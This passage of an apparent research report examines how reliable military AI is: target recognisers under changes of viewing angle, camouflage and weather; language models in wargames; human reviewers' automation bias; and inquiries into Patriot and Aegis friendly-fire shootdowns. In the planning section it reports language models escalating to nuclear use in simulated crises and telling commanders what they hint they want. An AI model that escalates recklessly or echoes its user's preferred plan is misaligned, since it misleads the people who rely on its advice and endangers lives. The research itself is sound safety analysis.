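Networks also rely on the background in MSTAR, an older and widely used collection of radar images of ten types of military vehicle. They score about 99% on it, but Shaya's network still scored 73.3% with the vehicle removed and only a thin frame of ground left. A larger model trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better overall on the standard tests and relied on the background even more. A buyer who saw only the headline score could not tell how much a model relied on the background.

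Another experiment isolated the effect of viewing angle, which the Air Force test could not do. Shaya trained every network on 230 images of each vehicle and varied how steeply the radar pointed down. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees from the test angle, 39% when it was 30 degrees away, and 26% when it was 45 degrees away. Spreading the same number of images over more angles did not help. A network trained only at 30 degrees scored 71.0% at 45 degrees, but one that divided its images between 15 and 30 degrees scored 63.9%, because it had fewer images from the angle closest to the test angle. Shaya did not test whether a much larger collection would change this.

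The most worrying result is that adding images of some vehicles from a new angle made other vehicles harder to recognise from that angle. A force will usually have images of some enemy vehicles from every angle and of others from only a few. Shaya imitated this by training a network on images of 40 vehicle types from 15 and 60 degrees, but withholding the 60-degree images for ten of the types. At 60 degrees, the network identified the other 30 types 68.6% of the time and the ten types 9.0% of the time. When none of the 40 types had training images at 60 degrees, the accuracy was 22.4%.

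The network labeled 89.5% of the images of vehicles missing from the library as one of the 30 types in it. According to Shaya, the network had learned to treat the steep angle itself as a sign that a vehicle was one of the 30, because every training image from 60 degrees showed one of them. An operator who saw that the network was usually right at that angle would have little reason to suspect its answer about a vehicle missing from the library.

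Shaya suggests a simple remedy for missing angles. The radar's angle is always known, so software can compare it with the angle of the nearest library image for each candidate vehicle and refer the case to an analyst if the gap is large. This would not address a change of scene, for which *ATRNet-STAR* also reports no good method. The numbers come from a single researcher's preprint and mostly from one network design. They concern civilian vehicles, and a secret military library may have far better coverage. Shaya could also have chosen a milder change than the jump from bare ground to cluttered ground, which would have reduced accuracy less.

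### Camouflage and weather

*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an object detector on real photographs of camouflaged military vehicles. The researchers, at TNO, a Dutch research organisation that works on defence, trained the detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged vehicle. The camouflaged test set had 303 photographs of seven types, including two self-propelled guns. The detector's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for how accurately it names and locates objects, fell from 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles to 56.8 on camouflaged ones.

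They then tried to repair the detector without training it on any real camouflaged vehicles. They used image-editing AI to add branches, nets and multi-spectral covers to the existing training photographs. (Multi-spectral covers change the texture of a vehicle's surface but leave most of its outline visible.) As a cruder alternative, the researchers drew black bars across the photographs. They also fine-tuned the editing software on a few real examples of camouflage and trained further detectors on its output.

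| Training images | No camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral | All camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real photographs only | 86.6 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 | 56.8 |
| With 25% black-bar images | 87.5 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 62.6 |
| With 25% AI-edited images | 87.7 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 | 69.9 |
| With 50% AI-edited images, after fine-tuning the editor | 85.6 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 | 64.9 |

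Camouflage lowered detection performance by 29.8 points, and the best overall method recovered 13.1 of them without reducing performance on uncamouflaged vehicles. That is a large gain for a force that has few photographs of an enemy's camouflage. Even black bars helped, apparently because they made the detector rely on parts of a vehicle.

The gains depended on knowing what the camouflage would look like. Training on the ordinary edited images did not improve the score on multi-spectral covers. It may have lowered the score, but results varied enough between runs that the drop could be chance. Fine-tuning raised the score on those covers, but the version that did best on them was worse on foliage. An enemy who learned which disguises a detector had trained on could choose another. The experiment did not test this, and most of the test photographs were close-ups from the ground in which a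 person could still see the vehicle clearly. A drone's image of the vehicle would usually be smaller and less distinct. Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting catches less than half of the targets because they are camouflaged.

Weather can change the type of errors an AI system makes as well as their number. *Beyond Clear Skies* (2026) tested software that spots small drones, using pairs of computer-generated scenes that were identical except for the weather. Snow raised the share of drones missed by 15.8 percentage points, and fog raised it by 12.7. The share of false detections hardly changed. In air defence, misses are the more dangerous error because a missed drone may kill the crew. In similar conditions, a munition hunting for guns might waste its flight but would not necessarily attack more of the wrong vehicles.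 Simulated weather allows a clean comparison, but it leaves out any effects the simulation's designers did not think to include.

Good measurements in bad weather are still scarce. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) observes that engineers develop and test most drone-detection systems in clear air. Infrared cameras depend less on daylight, but *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (2026) describes substantial differences between infrared datasets, and even within them, as weather, flight altitude, viewpoint and sensor vary.

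### Language models that plan and advise

Mistakes are harder to identify in a planning tool than in a tool that identifies vehicles. In 2025 the US Air Force compared AI tools with human staff in an exercise called DASH-2 (Breaking Defense, 2025). Each had to plan how to strike a given set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. According to ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*, the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but not all of the AI plans would have worked.

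Generating plans quickly helps less if someone then has to find the bad ones. If an officer needed two minutes to check each plan, checking all ten would take 20 minutes, longer than the staff took to write their three. The officers who described the exercise referred only to "AI tools", which may not have been language models.

Academic wargames have tested language models, mostly with diplomatic and nuclear crises. Developers seldom disclose all of their training text, so outsiders can't be sure that a scenario is new to a model. Researchers therefore change the scenario or its wording and compare the model's answers.

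In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had copies of a language model run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models in the study escalated to some extent, even when the scenario began without a conflict, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. The most severe behaviour came from a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which suggests that such training helps.

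Newer models still give cause for concern. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash against one another in 21 simulated nuclear crises, and the models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but became much more aggressive when the game had a deadline. A staff that had tested it only without a deadline would have overestimated its caution. All three models now have successors, and the games may exaggerate how readily any player escalates, because the players are trying to win and nobody dies.

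In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave a fictional crisis between the United States and China to 214 national security experts and to language models. The models' choices broadly agreed with the experts' but differed significantly on particular actions. The models also made much the same choices even when told that the people they were simulating were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths. Agreement on average can therefore hide a failure to respond to relevant information.

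Models can also respond to details that shouldn't matter. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth asked five models for advice in their own words and measured how much the meaning of the answers varied (*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, 2024). All five were inconsistent, and for most of them, rewording a question without changing its meaning could alter the advice more than the models' built-in randomness did. Manson, in her conversation with Bateman, says that models tend to agree with whoever is asking, so a commander who hints at a preferred plan may get it back as a recommendation.

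None of these experiments gave a model a commander's intent, changed the situation partway through, and then scored whether the model's next recommendation still served that intent. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who found that models given the same strategic instructions differed in the level of violence they treated as appropriate.

A direct test could use the river crossing. Testers would tell the model that the commander wants to get a column across safely and that munitions are searching a box of farmland for guns. They would then write two versions of the next report. If the report says in different words that the guns are still there, the model's advice should stay the same. If it says that the guns have left and a rescue crew has arrived, the advice should change. The test needs both versions because a model that always recommended continuing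 the search would pass the first.

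## Experiments on people who supervise machines

Armed forces usually rely on a person to catch a detector's or planning tool's mistakes before anyone fires. The value of this check depends on how often the reviewer accepts correct output and how often the reviewer rejects wrong output. Researchers have tried to measure similar rates, many by studying students or the general public and a few, more recently, by studying cadets and serving soldiers.

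### What a reviewer can correct

In the earlier example, the share of the detector's flags that were correct fell from 92% to 31% when guns became rare. Suppose a reviewer accepts 95% of the correct flags and rejects 80% of the wrong ones (both rates are invented). In the old mix of vehicles, he approves 1,710 of the 1,800 correct flags and 32 of the 160 wrong ones, so about 2% of approved strikes are wrong. In the new mix, he approves about 86 of the 90 correct flags and 40 of the 198 wrong ones, so about 32% of approved strikes are wrong, even though he accepts correct flags and rejects wrong ones at the same rates as before.

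To get the share of wrong strikes among those he approves back to 2%, he would have to reject about 99% of the wrong flags. If he is tired or trusts the software too much and rejects only 40% of them, about 58% of approved strikes are wrong.

Even a poor review is better than none, since 69% of strikes would be wrong if every flag led to a strike. The reviewer and the software together can also do better than either alone. If the reviewer judged all 10,000 vehicles alone at the same rates, he would approve 95 guns and 1,980 other vehicles. This comparison overstates the pair's advantage, because a person would reject an ordinary car far more reliably than a crane that the software had already mistaken for a gun. The gain depends on the reviewer and the software making different mistakes.

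This reviewer checks only whether a vehicle is a gun. By minute forty of the river crossing, only 20% of the guns could still fire on the column. If he approves working guns and wrecks equally often, about 14% of approved strikes serve the commander's purpose (68% × 20%), compared with about 6% without him. To do much better, he would need to know about the crossing and see which guns still work.

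### Civilians who received unreliable advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. Its opposite, algorithm aversion, is the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when there is good evidence that it is better than one's own judgement. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment that looked for both in 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to use the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary.

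Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. They then received advice attributed to either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied the stated source of the advice, whether it was right, and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. For comparison, some trials included no advice.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate what they know. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it too much. The finding for experts is less certain, because only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the survey's factual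 questions about AI correctly.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online who had no way to check a robot's advice. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. The robot's advice contradicted their answer at random half the time. Participants could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

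In the laboratory, people reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% on first answers to 53.8% after a disagreement. Online, they reversed it 67.3% of the time, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's agreement was as uninformative as its disagreement, yet it raised people's confidence by about 16 points out of 100. A humanoid appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed their answers 67.9% of the time for the humanoid robot and 65.1% of the time for a plain machine that gave its verdict in a text box.

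Participants had some reason to follow the robot. Their average confidence in their first answers was only about 55 out of 100, and the online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. It is more worrying that participants assumed the robot was competent although it had no track record and had told them it could be wrong. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, which would prevent some wrongful strikes. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military target identification and call for tests on people with relevant expertise.

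### Cadets and serving soldiers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the aircraft experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age from the earlier public sample who had attended university. Cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all the easier trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials with wrong advice, the adjusted estimates are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

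Training may explain the difference, but the experiment can't show that it does. The cadets knew more about AI, and the public took the survey in 2022, before AI chatbots became widespread. The cadets also got 77% of the practice trials right, while the public got 52%, barely above chance. The difference between the groups remains after adjusting for practice scores.

The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested "under these conditions" (8.5% against 4.6%), which Kahn and colleagues see as well-calibrated trust. But the researchers varied this description independently of whether the advice was right, so the advice was no more likely to be right when the adviser was described as tested. A careful staff could similarly put too much trust in a system after hearing of good test results from another region.

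Both groups apparently rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which Kahn and colleagues take as evidence that algorithm aversion is more common than automation bias. That figure is doubtful. They say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. However, 236 cadets each did five easier trials, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, which would give about 524 trials with advice in all. The analysis includes 516, so it seems to include many trials in which the advice matched the first answer and the participant had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure can't distinguish distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own answer.

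In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Australian researchers Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues put labels directly on the video instead of giving advice afterwards. In their experiment, 81 officer cadets operated a simulated remote weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds and decided whether to shoot a stranger who might be carrying a weapon, a camera or a phone. Some clips had correct labels, others had wrong labels or none. The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether cadets decided correctly.

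Wrong labels therefore did no measurable harm, but correct labels did not help, even where the cadets needed help. In one set of clips, they did much worse when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle. If the researchers' model is a standard logit, its estimates imply that in the sharper footage, cadets decided correctly about 93% of the time when he held a rifle and about 29% when he held a camera. The cadets knew from their briefing that the labels could be wrong, so they may have ignored them altogether. With only 81 participants, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

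The largest experiments with military personnel took place in Israel. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, used a replica of a real AI targeting system. Its two experiments involved 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system. The gap was largest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

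More detailed information closed the gap between the two sources. According to the abstract, explanations also encouraged people to evaluate the AI's recommendations more thoughtfully. But an explanation that makes people more willing to approve strikes is useful only if it helps them tell good recommendations from bad ones. Suppose it makes the reviewer in the earlier example accept 95% of correct flags instead of 80%, but also 35% of wrong ones instead of 20%. With guns rare, the share of approved strikes that are wrong would rise from about 35% to about 45%. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that both simplistic and mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

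### What officers say they trust

*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI for strategic decisions. Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents judge hypothetical systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature matters. He found that trust depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. According to a blog by Higher Education Whisperer (2024), the US personnel he surveyed were most comfortable with non-lethal AI and trusted lethal AI more if it protected their own troops.

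Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they don't trust. Commanders may do so because the alternative is slower or because headquarters expects it, so distrust reported in a survey doesn't show that they will reject the system's advice.

People may also be poor judges of what influences them. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a military field study, participants received advice on an ethical dilemma from a robot or a human. Many of those advised by the robot doubted that a computer could make moral judgements, and none said they had followed it blindly. When they agreed with the robot, they gave their own reasons, such as saving more lives. They may have thought independently, but people swayed by the advice might have given the same reasons.

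### Why the check weakens

People tend to become less attentive when there are few errors to find. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) cites Zerilli and colleagues, who argue that AI is often most dangerous when it is most reliable, because less reliable systems keep people alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied.

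A better detector can still be safer while conditions hold, even if its reviewer catches a smaller share of its errors. Suppose 20% of one detector's flags are wrong and an attentive reviewer rejects 80% of those, so that 4 wrong flags in every 100 flags get through. With a better detector, only 2% of flags are wrong, and a bored reviewer rejects just 20% of those, so 1.6 per 100 get through. But the reviewer's habits, like the software's parameters, were formed under the old conditions. If the share of wrong flags rises to 20%, 16 per 100 will get through until the reviewer becomes more alert.

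Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees, can strengthen or weaken a person's check on a machine, depending on whether the person or the machine answers first. The West Point cadets gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so anchoring would have helped them resist bad advice. An analyst who opens a picture already labelled "gun" starts from the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring people to think before they see AI advice, or showing the advice only on request, but an operator with nine seconds to abort does not have time for either.

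Reviewers can also lose the skill they need. Analysts who spend a year approving labels get little practice at identifying vehicles themselves, and Pfaff warns that such skills may be too difficult to regain when needed. Dobos and colleagues also describe "moral buffering", in which sharing a decision with a machine makes a person feel less responsible for it. They cite *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006), which examines the ethical problems of military decision aids.

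Even an alert and skilled reviewer may have too little information. If he sees only the heat image that the detector used, he may make the same mistake and take a rescue crane for a gun. His rejection rate for such vehicles could then fall from 80% to 40%. A second camera angle, a call to the rescue service or a report from troops nearby would give him an independent reason to reject the flag. Adding another reviewer who sees the same image would help less, because both might make the same mistake.

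### One operator and several weapons

Reviewing one flag at a time is easier than watching many weapons at once. Cummings studied the harder task with a simulated control station for the US Navy's Tactical Tomahawk missile. The controller watched missiles and targets on a map, with bars showing time to impact and remaining fuel, and used a second display to redirect missiles in flight. Early tests of a decision aid for this job showed that it could lead to automation bias, and more automation did not necessarily improve the controller's performance.

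A simple calculation gives the maximum number of munitions one person can supervise, which researchers call fan-out. If each munition can safely be left alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, an operator can supervise at most five (1 + 60/15). In an unfamiliar scene, each check might take 30 seconds and each munition might be safe to leave for only 30 seconds, which lowers the limit to two. An operator who handled five in training would then be overloaded when the software needed closer supervision.

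The limit is optimistic because it holds only if munitions need attention one after another. If the operator needs six of the nine available seconds to check a dive, and another munition dives less than three seconds after the first, there isn't enough time to check both. Identical munitions over the same field are quite likely to dive this close together because they tend to make the same mistakes.

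Time pressure may also change how people use the software. Cummings, Boussemart and colleagues, in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, designed a missile-planning experiment to test the hypothesis that people who are short of time rely more on automation to cope with the extra work. The West Point results don't isolate this effect because every trial had a time limit and the harder trials also hid parts of the aircraft.

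### From a screen to a command post

Experiments on civilians probably exaggerate some weaknesses of military staff. Many participants could barely do the aircraft task, and nobody in Holbrook's experiments had a second sensor or a colleague to consult. Trained analysts have more reason to trust their own judgement, and the West Point results suggest that they would follow bad advice less often. But training does not eliminate automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), concludes that system interfaces contribute to it even among highly trained pilots.

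The experiments may also make supervision look easier than it is. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes, and about half of the advice in it was wrong, so it could not show what happens to analysts after months of mostly correct flags. It also could not measure errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. Participants in all these studies knew that nobody would die, and no superior was demanding more targets.

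Real staffs also work under procedures, which can produce overreliance even if no member is individually biased. Kahn and colleagues give the example of standing orders that tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy justifies. Horowitz and Kahn make a similar point about US Patriot missile crews in 2003, whose established practice favoured the automated settings. An experiment on individuals at separate screens would not detect the effect of such procedures.

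The Israeli study's participants and software come closest to those in real targeting, so its evidence of algorithm aversion deserves more weight than results from students. But as Shereshevsky describes it, the study mainly found a difference in soldiers' willingness to approve strikes, which doesn't show how often they catch wrong recommendations. He also stresses that it is a single study with clear limitations. A commander who wants to know how often his own reviewers reject wrong recommendations would have to test them by mixing known errors into a long run of correct recommendations.

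## What inquiries into older automated weapons found

Official inquiries can reconstruct a failure more fully than press reports because investigators have access to recorded data, wreckage and witnesses. The best-known inquiries into automated weapons concern air-defence systems that ran on fixed rules, not machine learning. Engineers could find the rule that a friendly aircraft had matched and tighten it, but a neural network seldom contains a single readable rule. Findings about how the software went wrong therefore apply only loosely to newer systems, but those about failed equipment, missing information, short deadlines and crews' trust in the system apply much better, because these problems arise however the software works.

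### The Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them with software and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US secretary of defense. But its crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar transmissions.

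The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the first shootdown. Shortly before 3 a.m. local time on 23 March, a Tornado returning from Iraq began its descent to an air base in Kuwait. The crew of a Patriot battery saw it on their display as an anti-radiation missile coming directly at them. They queried it with identification friend or foe (IFF), which sends a signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile killed both airmen.

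The criteria for classifying a target as an anti-radiation missile were very broad because engineers had based them on the many such missiles available worldwide. A jet coming in to land could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq. The crew's training also concentrated on generic threats rather than on threats specific to Iraq or on spotting false alarms. It taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

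A friendly aircraft can fail to answer an identification friend or foe (IFF) query because its equipment is broken, so a missing reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is hostile. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and not every such failure triggered a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the IFF before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF. The board counted this as a contributory factor, although the codes would not have helped if the power failure had disabled all of the Tornado's IFF.

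The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They also could not see the wider air picture. The board thought that a fuller picture would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft with broken IFF.

DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's separate investigation found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. Those rules had allowed a shot that no coalition commander wanted, much as the box and target class in the river example allow a strike on an abandoned gun.

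### The F/A-18

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the 1970s and after the war led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance.

After the Tornado was lost, commanders wanted another check before any engagement. Batteries therefore put their launchers on standby but left the software in automatic mode. On 2 April, radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. In automatic mode, however, a ready launcher would fire at the track without a further command, and the first available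 one did. The interceptor's seeker then searched for a missile and found the F/A-18.

According to Central Command's summary, as reported in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries misidentified the jet as an Iraqi missile and soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Hawley says the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Both could be true if training had drifted from written procedure, but the summary gives too little detail to tell. An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not terminating the engagement after launch, a recommendation Hawley regards as hindsight bias.

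The Air Force then barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. They faced no more ballistic missiles, but according to Hawley the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission.

### Why crews trusted the automatic mode

The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot engaged all nine missiles, with eight successes and one probable success. Its other two engagements hit friendly aircraft, which was 18% of its eleven engagements but only about one in 20,000 coalition flights. This is the base-rate effect from the earlier example, with few missiles in place of few guns.

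The Defense Science Board said that heavy missile attacks would require largely automatic operation and trust in the software, but that this approach seemed poorly suited to this war. Hawley traces the mismatch to Patriot's automatic mode, which engineers adapted from Safeguard, an American defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space, whereas Patriot works in crowded airspace. Patriot's automatic mode was also nearly all-or-nothing, with few points at which an operator could influence an engagement.

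Early studies found the automatic mode too brittle for use against aircraft, and the first guidance for crews was not to use it. The Army relied on it against Iraqi missiles in the 1991 Gulf War, became overconfident, and then reduced its crews' experience level and training. Hawley warned of the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper. By his own account, an investigator later told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened in 2003.

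Hawley's main conclusion is that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic, even with somebody at the controls. A general who asked for his help described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Rote drills don't prepare people for that minute. Hawley calls crews trained this way brittle, like the software, because they also fail in situations nobody has rehearsed. After 2003, the Army taught crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications. But in 2017 Hawley reported that similar incidents still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script.

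### The Vincennes

In the Patriot cases people trusted software that was wrong, but in the USS Vincennes case of 1988 the crew misread correct data from their system. The Vincennes was a US Navy cruiser with Aegis, a system that combines radar, computers and missiles to defend ships. On 3 July the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

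The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed an airliner climbing steadily, although crew members had told the captain that a fighter was descending towards the ship. Their consoles gave altitude as a number, so an operator had to compare successive readings to see whether an aircraft was climbing. The inquiry suggested that stress and a fixed expectation of attack had distorted how the crew read the data.

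Telling crews to be more sceptical of the machine might have saved the Tornado but would not have helped Flight 655, because the Vincennes crew needed to give the display more weight than their own expectations. Both crews would have been helped by a way to check their beliefs against independent information, such as a direct display of climb or descent on the Vincennes or a wider air picture for the Patriot crew.

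### How Patriot and Aegis crews divide the work

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to Hawley's paper, compares the Aegis and Patriot communities in his book *Army of None* (2018). On an Aegis ship, the captain and crew write rules in advance, called doctrine statements, for what the system may do about particular kinds of track. They can switch these rules on and off and choose how much the system does by itself, keeping fully automatic fire for extreme situations. By Hawley's account, Patriot crews in 2003 mostly inherited their system's logic and learned to trust it.

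The Aegis practice is closer to mission command, because the officer who knows the operation's purpose also helps set the machine's limits and can change them when the situation changes. It does not solve the problem of expressing that purpose as a set of track characteristics. The comparison with Patriot is also not controlled, since a cruiser has a large specialist crew and a captain close at hand, while a Patriot battery may have a few soldiers and a poor radio link.

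### The Gettysburg

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Both crew members ejected and survived. The jets were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after an attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships. The Navy's redacted inquiry report, published a year later, attributes the decision to fire to the cruiser's captain, so automatic engagement was not the cause.

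Much of the equipment that should have informed him was unreliable. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes findings of frequent IFF faults and repeated losses of Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share positions. The operators on watch did not know that the IFF was failing. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the engagements. The radar aircraft overhead also had problems.

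The Houthis had responded to the attack sooner than expected, and commanders reassigned some strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the captain. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system listed the two jets as "unknown". The ship was in charge of the carrier group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group.

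The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. The group's legal adviser noticed friendly markings on what others had taken for a cruise missile, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer running the group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. Even a prompt order might have come too late for the first two jets, but the cruiser had also targeted a third, which it did not fire at. A human on the loop had the authority to stop the attack and information that something was wrong, but did not act in time.

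Despite the faults, the inquiry called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", according to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been ‘catastrophic’*. The Washington Times (2025) reports that "multiple data points" should have shown that the aircraft were friendly. The inquiry also found that people had relied too much on technology instead of judgement and had failed to voice concerns, according to The Maritime Executive's *USN Reports on Incidents During Truman's Deployment Citing Human Errors*.

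The Navy's short account, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), mentions training, cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" but no equipment faults, which on its own suggests that the remedy was better crews. However, a Navy officer told TWZ that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, and another said the service had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. The Navy also began 15 training initiatives. Twenty years earlier, the Defense Science Board had warned that Patriot, Aegis and airborne radar were a long way from reliably sharing and matching their tracks.

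### Later cases with less evidence

Three US F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait in March 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists them as losses to friendly fire, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that a Kuwaiti pilot mistakenly fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country's airspace. All the crews survived. There appears to be no published inquiry. If the account is right, the pilot made the same kind of mistake as the Patriot crews.

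A revised Danish military report, published in October 2026, concerns soldiers who fired at a supposed drone over a training area in September 2025. The first version put the shots about ten minutes after an airliner had passed. After witnesses disputed this, the military acknowledged that the soldiers had fired earlier, possibly as the airliner was passing, according to Antena 3's *Danemarca ar fi încercat să doboare un avion de pasageri*. The article's headline, that the soldiers tried to shoot down the airliner, goes further than the report. Without a reliable record of times, an inquiry may not be able to establish even what people were shooting at.

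Lessons can also come slowly even when records are good. The British inquiry into the Tornado took 12 months, partly because the Americans' technical data did not fit British systems, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee's *Twenty-First Report*. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) reports that the F/A-18 findings took more than 20 months to appear. Major combat had ended long before the crews had access to the findings of either inquiry.

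### Whether training can make such accidents rare

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are "normal", meaning that a system's design makes them inevitable. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. If its parts are also tightly linked, the effects spread before anyone can intervene. The F/A-18 case fits this theory well. A false track, an ambiguous order and a launcher that fired as soon as it was ready were each manageable, but a standby procedure that was itself a safety measure helped turn them into a shootdown.

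Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe studied organisations that run dangerous operations with few accidents, such as air traffic control centres, nuclear submarines and the flight decks of aircraft carriers. Members of these high-reliability organisations look for small errors and treat a long run of success with suspicion. Much of the Gettysburg case supports their theory, since people had known about the faulty IFF for weeks and better reporting could have warned the operators on watch. Hawley draws on both theories, calling the Patriot shootdowns normal accidents but also saying that Patriot units fell short of the standard of a high-reliability organisation.

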